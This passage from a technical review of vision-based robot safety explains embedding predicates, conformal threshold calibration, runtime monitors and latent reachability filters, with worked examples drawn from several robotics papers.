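In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested how much these unintended features matter in a system that learns to avoid whatever a single constraint image shows. In one experiment, a simulated car must stay at least 0.5 m from the position in the image, whatever its heading, but the image inevitably shows a heading too. The researchers compared the latent states of a world model using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings.

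With the raw latent states, the filter had a false-positive rate of 0.480. The paper's precision and recall figures are consistent only if "positive" means safe, so the filter classified almost half of the unsafe states as safe. These include states from which the car can no longer avoid the forbidden region. The researchers then trained a projector, a small network that maps each latent state to a new vector, so that cosine similarity between the new vectors follows the true distance between car positions. The false-positive rate fell to 0.082, compared with 0.041 for a filter trained for one fixed region.

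The projector does this by keeping position and discarding heading, so each projected vector corresponds to more states. Checking whether the car is near the forbidden position doesn't require heading, but predicting a collision does. When the filter received only projected vectors for both the car and the constraint, it kept the car safe for 50.4% of the starting states from which safety was possible, down from 92.4%. The projected embedding is therefore suitable for the predicate, but motion prediction should use the original embedding.

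Training the projector also requires a similarity score for many pairs of images, which makes reference images less convenient. In simulation, the score came from the car's exact position. For a real arm sweeping small objects across a table, Agrawal and colleagues computed it from the objects' pixel coordinates in 300 labelled trajectories. Once the projector was trained, a user could forbid a new region of the table with a single picture, as long as the picture resembled the world model's training images. A projector trained on object positions would not help with a rule about liquid.

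### Describing the target in words

A text target such as "liquid on the floor" avoids the accidental details of a photograph, such as the particular floor and camera angle. It requires an encoder that maps text and images into the same space, which CLIP does but DINOv2 and ordinary world models do not. Kapoor and colleagues tried text targets with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 16 images from a simulated home. A prompt about a fireplace and coffee table had higher cosine similarity with the first eight images, which show those objects, and the similarity fell as the objects left the view. A prompt about hardwood floors and white walls showed the opposite trend.

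This is encouraging but limited evidence for writing a safety predicate from text. The test ranked images by similarity without looking for a threshold that separates true from false, and both prompts described large parts of a room. A phrase such as "a hand within half a metre of the gripper" specifies a distance, which the similarity score may not track. Text is probably most useful for writing a first version of a predicate, which the engineer can check against labelled images before relying on it.

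### Single images, world models and memory

World models encode information about previous images and actions, while DINOv2 and CLIP embed only single images. Kapoor and colleagues argue that world models trained to reconstruct their input often preserve much of the original encoder's geometry. The encoder's training data matters too. For recordings from DROID, a large dataset of real robot-arm demonstrations, they used the image encoder of a video model trained on DROID. It represents each frame with 3,840 numbers and, according to the paper, separates the relevant scenes better than DINOv2.

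Even this encoder could not supply information that a single frame lacks. One predicate was meant to detect that the gripper had released an object. The gripper is open both before a grasp and after a release, so the two phases look alike. The predicate flagged every true release frame (a recall of 1.000), but only 16.2% of the frames it flagged were release frames. Its accuracy over all frames was 16.3%, about the same as that of a predicate that is always true.

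The paper also reports that the monitor identified the order "hold, then release" correctly in every test episode. This is little evidence that the release predicate works, because a predicate that is true almost everywhere is also true after every grasp. The engineer could instead use a predicate for an open gripper, which the image does show, and express the order with the formula "eventually (holding and eventually (open))". This still needs a reliable predicate for "holding", whose precision in the same test was 0.721.

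### Patches and distances

The engineer can compare two images using either a single vector for each whole image or the vectors of all its patches. A single vector is compact but may dilute the effect of a small hazard. If the encoder averages 256 patches and a fingertip changes one of them, the average moves by 1/256 of that change. Comparing patch by patch retains the local change but also counts every other difference between the images.

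The effect of those other differences depends on the distance function. L1 adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, and L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a puddle changes one number in one patch by 1, while a small camera movement changes one number in each of 256 patches by 0.1. Separately, the puddle produces an L1 distance of 1 and the camera movement 25.6. The L2 distances are 1 and 1.6. Kapoor and colleagues recommend L1 where outliers should be ignored, but a hazard that occupies a single patch is such an outlier.

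Chamfer distance treats each image as an unordered set of patch vectors. For every patch in one image, it finds the most similar patch in the other and adds the squared L2 distance between them, then does the same in the opposite direction. If two images differ only in whether a puddle is on the left or the right, and the patch vectors contain no position information, the chamfer distance is zero. Chamfer distance therefore suits "there is a puddle somewhere in view" better than "the hand is close to the gripper", which depends on where things are.

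Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) count as identical. ETL requires a distance that is never negative, so an engineer would use 1 minus the similarity. Neither cosine similarity nor chamfer distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so arguments such as the 2ε rule do not apply to them.

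In the eight-image experiment with DINOv2, the two clusters of views appeared with all four distances. The distances differed in how strongly they responded to a slight change of view, and L2 showed the finest gradations. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as useful for steering a robot towards a goal image, but it is a drawback for a spill predicate. The eight images contained no hazard and came from one home, so they cannot show which distance would detect a spill.

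When a planner used the distances to choose actions, only L2 gave a positive satisfaction score for visiting two rooms in sequence. However, the researchers scored all the plans with L2, which they had also used to train the world model, and this probably favoured L2. In a task of pushing granules into a target arrangement, planning with L1 ended closer to the target than planning with L2 under two of the three specifications. The 2026 paper advises matching the distance to the encoder's training, using cosine for encoders trained to match images with text and L2 for those trained to reconstruct images. The same paper uses cosine with the reconstruction-trained encoder for DROID, so the researchers themselves treat the advice as a starting point. An engineer with labelled images can compute all four distances in minutes and compare how well each separates the two classes.

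### A classifier trained on failures

An engineer can train a classifier on examples of spills and non-spills instead of describing a spill with reference pictures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a small network that maps a latent state to one number. The sign of that number is the predicate, and a negative sign means failure.

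Training pushes the scores of safe images above a chosen margin m and those of failure images below −m. With m = 0.5, a safe image with a score of 0.8 adds nothing to the training loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.3. A failure image with a score of 0.2 is on the wrong side of zero and adds 0.7. The network can learn to ignore the floor and the lighting if they vary independently of the label in the training images. If every spill in the data happened on the same table, the network may learn to recognise the table.

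In the real-robot example, the arm had to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without a spill and 150 in which sweets fell out. They then labelled the visible failures by hand. Spilling sweets does no harm, but causing real failures would be unacceptable if the failure were contact with a person's hand, so those failures would have to be staged with a dummy or simulated.

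A classifier also lacks two properties of a distance. Its score may not measure how close the robot is to failure, because the training loss does not distinguish a near miss from a perfectly safe scene once both are beyond the margin. What the classifier counts as unsafe is also fixed after training. In the table-sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues compared their system, which uses the projector, with three fixed filters, each with a classifier for one forbidden region. When a new constraint image showed a region between the second and third, their system detected it as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

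### Predicting robustness from images

Another approach defines the predicates over the physical state and trains an encoder to estimate their robustness from images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for specifications that change after training. Each number the monitor predicts has a defined meaning, such as the robot's clearance from the nearest pedestrian minus the required minimum.

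The formulas use past-time Signal Temporal Logic, whose operators cover only the present and past steps ("the path was clear throughout the last four steps"), so the monitor can evaluate them without predicting the future. The experiments used seven predicates and a history of 16 past steps plus the present. Storing every predicate's value at every step would take 7 × 17 = 119 numbers. The researchers instead used basic temporal statements, which they call atoms. Each atom applies "always" or "eventually" to one predicate over one of five time windows, which gives 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 numbers.

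The monitor can evaluate any combination of atoms joined by "and" and "or" by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If "the front was clear throughout the last four steps" has an estimated robustness of 1.2 and "the goal was near at some time in the last eight steps" has 0.3, their conjunction has 0.3. Minimums and maximums never increase the worst-case error, so if every atom is wrong by at most 0.5, every such combination is too. A single calibration of the atoms therefore covers the whole family of formulas. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that the atoms' robustness values are the least information from which decoders of this kind can evaluate every formula in the family. This follows because each atom is itself a formula in the family, so any sufficient representation must determine its value.

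An alternative version predicts only the seven current values and stores them. It can handle nested temporal formulas, but its error margin grows with the length of the history because it must cover the worst of the stored predictions. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the margin for "the front was clear" was 0.21 over the shortest window and 2.25 over 16 steps, compared with 0.33 and 0.56 for the version that predicts atoms.

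On real driving data, the atom version confirmed that the front, left and right were clear at 77% of moments. They were clear almost all the time, so at most of the remaining 23% of moments the monitor failed to confirm a condition that was true. Another condition was true at 62% of moments. The monitor confirmed it at 32.6% of moments, and about 9% of those confirmations were wrong. The monitor's inputs were small overhead images rendered from the recorded traffic, so the test did not include the difficulties of real camera images.

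The approach restores physical units, which embedding distances lack, but it needs the true state for every training episode. It also cannot express a condition for which nobody has a formula over the state, such as "the worktop looks too cluttered". The four forms differ most in what a new condition requires after the initial training.

| Form of predicate | Labels in the experiments | Cost of a new condition | Main limitation |
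|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to reference images | Labelled recordings for the threshold | One or more images and a threshold | Background and viewpoint affect the result |
| Distance after a trained projector | Object positions in 300 trajectories, plus 4,000 labelled images for the threshold | One image, if the projector keeps the relevant feature | Ignores features that the projector drops |
| Failure classifier | 1,300 trajectories, with visible failures labelled by hand | New examples of failure and retraining | No reliable measure of closeness to failure |
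| Predicted robustness of state-based predicates | True state in 5,000 training and 1,000 calibration episodes (simulated crossing) | Nothing for a new combination of atoms; otherwise state labels and retraining | Needs a formula over the physical state |

One specification can mix these forms. The 2025 version of ETL allows any predicate f(z) > 0, where f is a real-valued function of the embedding, so a classifier for spills can appear in the same formula as a reference image of the charger. The formula's truth value is still well defined, but its robustness combines values on different scales, as it does with metres and degrees. If classifier scores typically range over several units and embedding distances over a few hundredths, the distance will usually determine the minimum, even when the spill is the more urgent problem. The engineer has to rescale the scores before a planner or monitor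 uses more than the sign of the combined robustness.

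## Setting the threshold and measuring agreement with the truth

An embedding predicate needs a threshold before it can be true or false, and the geometry of the embeddings doesn't determine one. Engineers set it using recordings in which every frame is labeled with whether the physical condition held. In their 2026 paper on monitoring, Kapoor and colleagues describe two procedures. The F1-optimal threshold matches the labels as closely as possible, as measured by F1 score, while the conformal threshold comes with a bound on missed detections in future runs.

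### The F1-optimal threshold

Suppose the predicate is "there is a spill ahead", which is true if the distance to the nearest spill picture is at most ε. It can flag a dry floor (a false positive) or miss a spill (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged frames that contain a spill, and recall is the share of spill frames that the predicate flags. The F1 score, which equals 1 only if there are no errors, combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

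A program finds the best threshold by trying every distance in the recordings. Other values are unnecessary because the three counts change only at those distances. Here is the calculation for eight invented frames.

| Distance, tried as ε | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of this frame | spill | spill | dry | spill | dry | dry | spill | dry |
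| F1 at this ε | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.35 gives the highest F1, detecting three of the four spills with one false alarm. Raising it to 0.55 would catch the fourth spill but add two false alarms, which lowers F1. F1 weights a missed spill and a false alarm equally, which is rarely what an engineer wants for a hazard. It also measures fit only on these recordings and gives no bound for new runs.

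### The conformal threshold and its guarantee

The conformal procedure gives each calibration run one score, which is the largest distance among the frames in which the condition really held. A threshold below this score would miss at least one of those frames. The procedure then sets the threshold to the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the error level the engineer has chosen.

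With 40 runs and α = 0.10, k is 0.90 × 41 = 36.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 37th smallest score. With nine runs, k is 9 and the threshold is the largest score. With eight runs, k is also 9, but there is no ninth score, so no finite threshold has the guarantee. One of Kapoor and colleagues' tests on real robot recordings had ten calibration episodes. At α = 0.10, a conformal threshold from ten episodes would be the largest score, so a single mislabelled frame could determine it.

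Under the theorem, the predicate detects every positive frame of a new run with probability at least 1 − α if that run and the calibration runs are exchangeable. If the hardest positive frame is within the threshold, so are all the others, so the proof only needs to consider that frame's score. Exchangeability makes this score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 41 when it is ranked together with the 40 calibration scores. It is within the threshold, which is the 37th smallest calibration score, if its rank is 37 or lower. This has probability 37/41, or 90.2%, and ties can only increase it.

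The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new run. Without it, k would be 36 and the probability would be 36/41, or 87.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the "+ 1" and so treats its error level as approximate.

The guarantee applies to whole runs because successive frames are nearly identical, so 40 runs of 200 frames do not provide 8,000 independent tests. Under the guarantee, the predicate detects every positive frame in about nine runs out of ten, but it may miss all of them in the remaining runs.

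Kapoor and colleagues also require every calibration run to contain at least one positive frame. Suppose an engineer ignores this and only 20 of the 40 calibration runs contain a spill. The other 20 have a score of minus infinity, so the 37th smallest score overall is the 17th smallest among the spill runs. The guarantee for a new run with a spill is then 17/21, or 81%. If only 5% of all runs contained a spill, a predicate that was never true would have perfect recall in the other 95%, where there is nothing to detect. A useful guarantee for a rare hazard must therefore be conditional on the hazard occurring.

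### False alarms, small calibration sets and several predicates

The theorem places no limit on false alarms. A predicate that flags every frame satisfies it, and the "release" predicate described earlier came close to doing so. Bounding false alarms requires calibration on normal runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses such calibration for a two-armed robot to limit the share of normal runs that trigger an alert, but it does not bound missed failures. An engineer with recordings of both failures and normal runs can calculate both limits on the threshold. If detecting spills requires a threshold of at least 0.55 and avoiding false alarms requires one below 0.30, no threshold meets both requirements, and the engineer needs different reference pictures or another encoder.

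The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. The set actually recorded gives a fixed threshold, whose long-run success rate may be higher or lower than 90%. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For 40 runs, the parameters are 37 and 4, which give an average rate of 90.2%, but about 42% of calibration sets give a rate below 90%, and about 13% give one below 85%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports the same effect in experiments, where the average over many failure predictors met the bound but many individual predictors did not.

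More runs reduce this variation. The variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), α(1 − α)/(n + 2), gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points with 40 runs and 0.9 with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 calibration points as sufficient for most purposes, but collecting that many takes a lot of robot time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used between 158 and 209 labelled episodes. An engineer with only 40 runs can set the threshold at the largest score instead of the 37th. If the runs are independent, the chance that the threshold falls short of 90% is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, but the larger threshold will cause more false alarms.

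A specification with several predicates has a weaker joint guarantee. If three predicates each have α = 0.10, their failures might occur in different runs. The union bound adds the three error probabilities, so the chance that all three have perfect recall is only guaranteed to be at least 0.70. Calibrating each predicate at α = 1/30 restores the guarantee to 0.90. This requires at least 29 runs, and with 40 runs it uses the largest score for every predicate.

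Hoxha and colleagues avoid the union bound by calibrating one joint score. They divide the error in each predicted value by a typical scale for that value and keep only the largest ratio in each run. The same method works for embedding distances, and a single calibrated number then sets all the thresholds. In their simulated pedestrian crossing, the error margin for "the front was clear throughout the last four steps" was 3.76 with a baseline that corrected separately for each time step and 0.38 with a joint score over those steps. Some of the difference may come from the baseline's two-sided error intervals, since the joint score counts only overestimates of safety.

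### Conditions for which recall is the wrong target

High recall is the right aim for "there is a spill ahead", because missing the spill is the dangerous error. For a predicate such as "the view looks normal", which is true if the view is close enough to a picture from ordinary operation, the dangerous error is a false positive, because it lets the robot drive into the hazard. A false negative only stops the robot unnecessarily. Suppose the strangest harmless frame is at distance 0.50 from the nearest normal picture and a small spill is at 0.45. A threshold chosen for perfect recall must be at least 0.50, so it counts the spill as normal.

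The four-frame grasp example had this form because its targets showed the object ungrasped. Calibrating that predicate for recall tends to raise its threshold, which makes a missed grasp more likely.

For a "still safe" predicate, the engineer should calibrate on the unsafe frames. Each run's score is then the smallest distance at which an unsafe frame occurs, and the threshold must lie just below one of the lowest scores. With 40 runs that contain unsafe frames and α = 0.10, this is the fourth smallest score. By the same ranking argument, the probability that the predicate accepts no unsafe frame in a new run that contains some is at least 37/41.

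Goals can also need this treatment. If a robot opens its gripper as soon as "the bottle stands on the table" evaluates to true, a false positive will make it drop the bottle.

When unsafe moments are rare, a monitor can have high precision and still wrongly confirm safety at many of them. On real driving data, one of Hoxha and colleagues' monitors confirmed a safety condition at 85.0% of moments, and 98.5% of these confirmations were correct. But the condition was true at 96% of moments, and the monitor confirmed it at 31.9% of the moments when it was false. This monitor was calibrated to cover one random moment per episode. A stricter calibration, covering every moment of an episode, produced no false confirmations but confirmed the condition at only 52.0% of moments.

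### How closely ETL monitors match the true state

Kapoor and colleagues call an ETL monitor semantically correct if its verdict matches that of a state-based monitor for the same condition at every step of every run. No finite number of runs can establish this, so they estimate it from samples. They report precision, recall, F1 and agreement, which is the share of frames on which the two verdicts match.

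The most controlled test used a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. A controller with obstacle avoidance produced 100 runs, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. The encoder came from the world model in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. "Reach" meant coming within 0.25 of a point in one corner, "avoid" meant staying more than 0.5 from an obstacle, and α was 0.10. For "avoid", precision and recall refer to detecting that the car is too close to the obstacle.

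| Condition | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | F1-optimal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| Reach | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Avoid | F1-optimal | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| Avoid | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |

The agreement figures make the predicates look more accurate than they are because both conditions are rare. The precision, recall and agreement for "reach" imply that the car was at the goal in about 5% of frames, so a predicate that was always false would have agreed with the truth about 95% of the time. F1 is more informative, at 0.85 for "reach" and 0.80 for "avoid". The monitor also classified every test run correctly for a sequence of two goals. A combined reach-and-avoid condition had the same results as "reach" alone and adds no evidence, because the goal and the obstacle zone do not overlap.

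Kapoor and colleagues write on their project page that calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 "while maintaining precision", but in their paper precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79, so the share of detections that were wrong rose from 13% to 21%. These figures are for detecting the goal, where a missed arrival is usually harmless. For the obstacle, where recall matters for safety, the conformal threshold lowered recall slightly.

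The same happened on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. For a task with a grasp followed by a placement, the conformal threshold reduced recall from 0.999 to 0.883 for the grasp and from 1.000 to 0.916 for the placement. This can happen because α = 0.10 allows some misses, and the F1-optimal threshold already produced almost none. The conformal threshold therefore doesn't always give higher recall than the F1-optimal one. An engineer who wants high recall can calculate both thresholds and use the larger, since raising a threshold never removes a true detection and so preserves the guarantee.

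These results don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns the share of runs with no missed frame, while the reported recall is the share of frames detected across all runs.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared ETL with two detectors that learn what successful runs look like. PCA-kmeans clusters embeddings from successful runs and measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest cluster centre. logpZO fits a probability model to the embeddings from successful runs and treats unlikely new ones as suspicious. The comparison used the MetaWorld task and two tasks from D3IL, another simulated collection. In one D3IL task an arm stacks coloured blocks, and in the other it sorts them into matching boxes. The numbers are F1 scores.

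| Task | ETL, F1-optimal threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| MetaWorld | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL has the best average with the F1-optimal threshold, but its lead over logpZO is small for three tasks and disappears with the conformal threshold. Its score of 0.593 on sorting would be too low for a safety monitor. If precision and recall were equal, the monitor would miss about four in ten positive frames, and about four in ten of its detections would be wrong. No method did better on that task, so the embeddings probably do not separate correct from incorrect sorting.

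There is less evidence from real robots. On five DROID episodes, each with two to four phases such as moving an object and then a cloth, ETL had a mean F1 of 0.813 and a mean agreement of 0.940. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, had a mean F1 of 0.390 and an agreement of 0.567. For each phase, it received a frame and the desired behaviour and had to judge whether the robot had completed that behaviour. ETL identified the order of the phases in four episodes and the vision-language model in two.

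Five episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, because four correct out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. ETL's F1 also varied between episodes, from 0.968 in a two-phase episode to 0.531 in the four-phase one, where the vision-language model scored higher, at 0.585. Qwen2-VL-2B is a 2024 model with only two billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the larger vision-language models available in 2026.

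A separate DROID test used 25 grasp-and-release episodes, 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The "holding" predicate detected 75% of the holding frames and agreed with the labels on 70.1% of all frames, far below the agreement in simulation.

### Where the labels come from

Setting either threshold requires the true value of the condition in every calibration frame. This seems circular, because the argument for embedding predicates was that the robot lacks the state variables that determine the condition. In the 25-episode test, the labels came from the gripper's position sensor. A frame counted as "holding" if the sensor's signal was above 0.5, and as "release" if it was below 0.15 after an earlier hold. A robot with that sensor could evaluate both conditions directly, without an encoder.

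Those labels can also be wrong, because the gripper signal measures only whether the gripper is closed. An arm that closes on empty air is labeled as holding an object. A threshold fitted to these labels can agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about whether the arm is holding an object. The conformal guarantee has the same limit, since it bounds only disagreement with the labels.

The circularity is less serious if the true state is available during calibration but not afterwards. A simulator provides the true state for every frame, and most of the ETL results rely on this. The guarantee then holds for simulated runs. It carries over to the real robot only if simulated and real runs are exchangeable, which is doubtful because their lighting and textures differ.

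Engineers can also install extra sensors for the calibration runs. A motion-capture system could measure the distance between gripper and hand in the real kitchen, and the robot could later work with its camera alone. Hoxha and colleagues' monitor follows this pattern. However, the extra equipment must not change the camera images. If the person wears reflective markers during calibration, the threshold applies to hands with markers and may not hold for bare hands.

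Neither method helps with a condition that no sensor measures, such as a worktop too cluttered for a hot pan, so people have to supply the labels. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work to one decision per run. A person watches a recording and stops it as soon as the robot's behaviour looks unsafe. In one experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate.

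The frame at which the person stops each unsafe run becomes a target. The system raises an alert when the distance from the current view to the nearest target is at most r. This rule is an embedding predicate with the minimum as its aggregation. To set r, a program measures the distance from each target to the nearest other target and selects the k-th smallest of these distances, with k given by the same formula as before. Feldman and colleagues prove that the usual guarantee holds even though the same frames serve as both targets and calibration data, which matters when there are few failures to learn from. A refined version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe frame from the distance to the nearest target, which reduces false alarms and keeps the guarantee.

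Because the hazard is rare, the result is conditional on danger. On average, the system fails to alert in at most a fraction α of the runs that the person would stop. Multiplying α by the frequency of such runs gives the limit on overall risk. If 45 of 200 flights are unsafe and α = 0.10, at most about 2.25% of all flights would become unsafe without an alert. In 20 random splits of the data, each with 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for fitting, the average miss rate stayed below α for every encoder tested. The false alarm rate depended on the encoder, and a simple linear compression of the images produced fewer false alarms than CLIP.

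Under this theorem, an alert at any point in an unsafe run counts as a success, even an alert at take-off that is unrelated to the later danger. The alert may also not come until the frame where the person would have stopped the run, which is too late for the robot to react. Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling a frame several steps earlier to gain time.

Human labels also vary from person to person. If two people label the data, the researchers recommend fitting a separate predicate to each person's labels and checking whether each predicate covers the frames the other person flagged. If not, the system can alert when either predicate is true.

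The number of labelled failures remains the practical limit. The quadcopter failed in more than a fifth of its flights, so 200 recordings included enough failures. If a household robot encountered a spill once in 500 runs, collecting 40 spill runs would take about 20,000 runs, so an engineer would have to stage the spills. The guarantee would then hold only for spills that resemble the staged ones.

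## Predicting violations in order to prevent them

An embedding predicate can detect that sweets have spilled onto a table, but the robot has to act while it can still prevent the spill. If an arm has jerked an open bag upwards too fast, the sweets may still be inside, but no later movement will keep them there. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates the states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. It traditionally needs explicit state variables and equations of motion, but Nakamura and colleagues applied it to the latent states of a world model.

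### The safety Bellman equation

The calculation starts from the failure classifier described earlier, a function ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. The states with negative ℓ form the failure set. The value V(z) is the lowest ℓ the robot will encounter from z onwards if it always takes the best available action. A negative V(z) therefore means that failure is unavoidable. V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

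V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) )

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after the action. Suppose an arm lifting an open bag can only continue or brake. Working backwards from the states that no longer change gives the values.

| Latent state | ℓ | If the lift continues | If the arm brakes | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets spilled | −0.6 | still spilled | still spilled | −0.6 |
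| Bag set down | 0.7 | stays down | stays down | 0.7 |
| Bag tipping | 0.2 | spilled | spilled | min(0.2, −0.6) = −0.6 |
| Fast lift | 0.5 | tipping | set down | min(0.5, max(−0.6, 0.7)) = 0.5 |
| Slow lift | 0.8 | fast lift | set down | min(0.8, max(0.5, 0.7)) = 0.7 |

The tipping bag has a positive ℓ because nothing has spilled yet, but its V is negative. A filter that checked only ℓ for the next state would allow the step from fast lift to tipping. Checking V makes the filter brake during the fast lift, the last state in which braking can still prevent a spill.

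### Learning the value and the fallback policy

Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning because a real latent state has far too many possible values for a table. In one of their experiments, the state consisted of 544 numbers. They train two networks: a critic, which estimates the value of each action, and an actor, which learns to choose the action with the highest value and then serves as the fallback policy. Both networks train on runs simulated by the world model, so their training causes no new spills. In an experiment with a simulated car, each simulated run began from a recorded observation and lasted at most 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the training data.

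The learned version also includes a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) )

Without discounting, the equation can have several solutions. For the bag that stays on the table, V = min(0.7, V) holds for every number up to 0.7, whereas the discounted equation allows only 0.7. But discounting also gives distant failures less weight. With γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.5 in every state before a spill with ℓ = −0.6, the value is −0.49 one step before the spill and about +0.03 eight steps before, even if the spill is already unavoidable. A filter for slow-developing failures therefore needs γ very close to 1.

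At each step, the world model predicts the result z′ of the task policy's proposed action. The filter carries out this action if V(z′) exceeds a margin ε, and otherwise uses the fallback policy's action. In theory ε can be zero, but to allow for errors, Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 for simulated manipulation and 0.3 for the real arm.

The simulated car moved at 1 m/s and had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. This problem is small enough to solve exactly. The learned V had the correct sign for 97.6% of states, wrongly classifying 0.3% as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A value function trained on the car's true state had the correct sign for 98.0%. The fallback policy failed for 10 (4%) of the 250 starting states from which the car could have stayed safe.

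The filter was too cautious when the world model's training data contained no right turns. It classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Missing data about failures is more dangerous, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a run that ended with both red blocks on the table after 28 steps, the failure classifier reported a failure only at the end. The value function had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

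The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

| Controller | Safe success | Red block knocked over | Task incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
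| With the latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter prevented almost half of the violations without stopping the robot from completing its task. One run in five still ended with a fallen block. The violation rates with and without the filter each come from 50 runs and have a standard error of about six or seven percentage points.

In one test, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets. One policy learned from demonstrations in which the arm grasped the closed end of the bag while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. Adding the filter reduced that to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A second policy, trained on safe grasps, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with a good policy.

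### Changing the failure set with an image

These filters have a fixed failure set, so each new rule requires a new value function. AnySafe (Agrawal et al.), which forbids whatever a constraint image shows, avoids this by giving the value function the constraint image's latent state as a second input. Its margin function is the negative similarity between the current view and the constraint image, as measured by the trained projector. Training uses randomly chosen images from the world model's dataset as constraints.

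At run time, the filter intervenes when the predicted value is at most a threshold δ. If δ is −0.6, every view with a similarity of 0.6 or more counts as a failure. Conformal calibration sets δ from pairs of images that people or sensors have labelled as similar. The user can change δ without retraining because subtracting a constant from ℓ lowers the exact solution V by the same amount.

The calibration guarantee bounds how often the similarity measure misses a random pair of images that should count as similar. It does not cover a whole run or V, which contains additional errors from reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues assume that these errors are small.

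They tested this with a simulated car and three calibration sets, each with a different definition of "too close". The runs started from states where safety was possible.

| Required distance | Smallest distance in a run, on average | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 92.4% |

The threshold controls the average distance, but between 8 and 12% of runs still entered the forbidden region. A filter trained for one fixed region kept 90.8% of runs out of it, so accepting any constraint image did not measurably reduce safety. A filter that accepted any constraint position and was given the car's true position kept 98.8% of runs out.

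The researchers tested the AnySafe filter on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table. They replayed 30 recorded motions that had pushed objects close to a forbidden region. With the filter, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. Lowering the calibration error level from 0.1 to 0.01 made the filter intervene earlier and leave a larger gap.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

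A switching filter replaces the task policy's action with one that moves away from danger as strongly as possible. This can prevent a spill by stopping the robot from completing its task. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary of the safe set. As *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes, a filter based on this function leaves a safe action unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that restores safety.

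*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses the learned value V for this purpose. Its rule requires the value after the action to be at least a fixed fraction of the current best value. If the fraction is 0.85 and that value is 0.6, the next value must be at least 0.51. The filter therefore starts correcting actions well before the value reaches zero.

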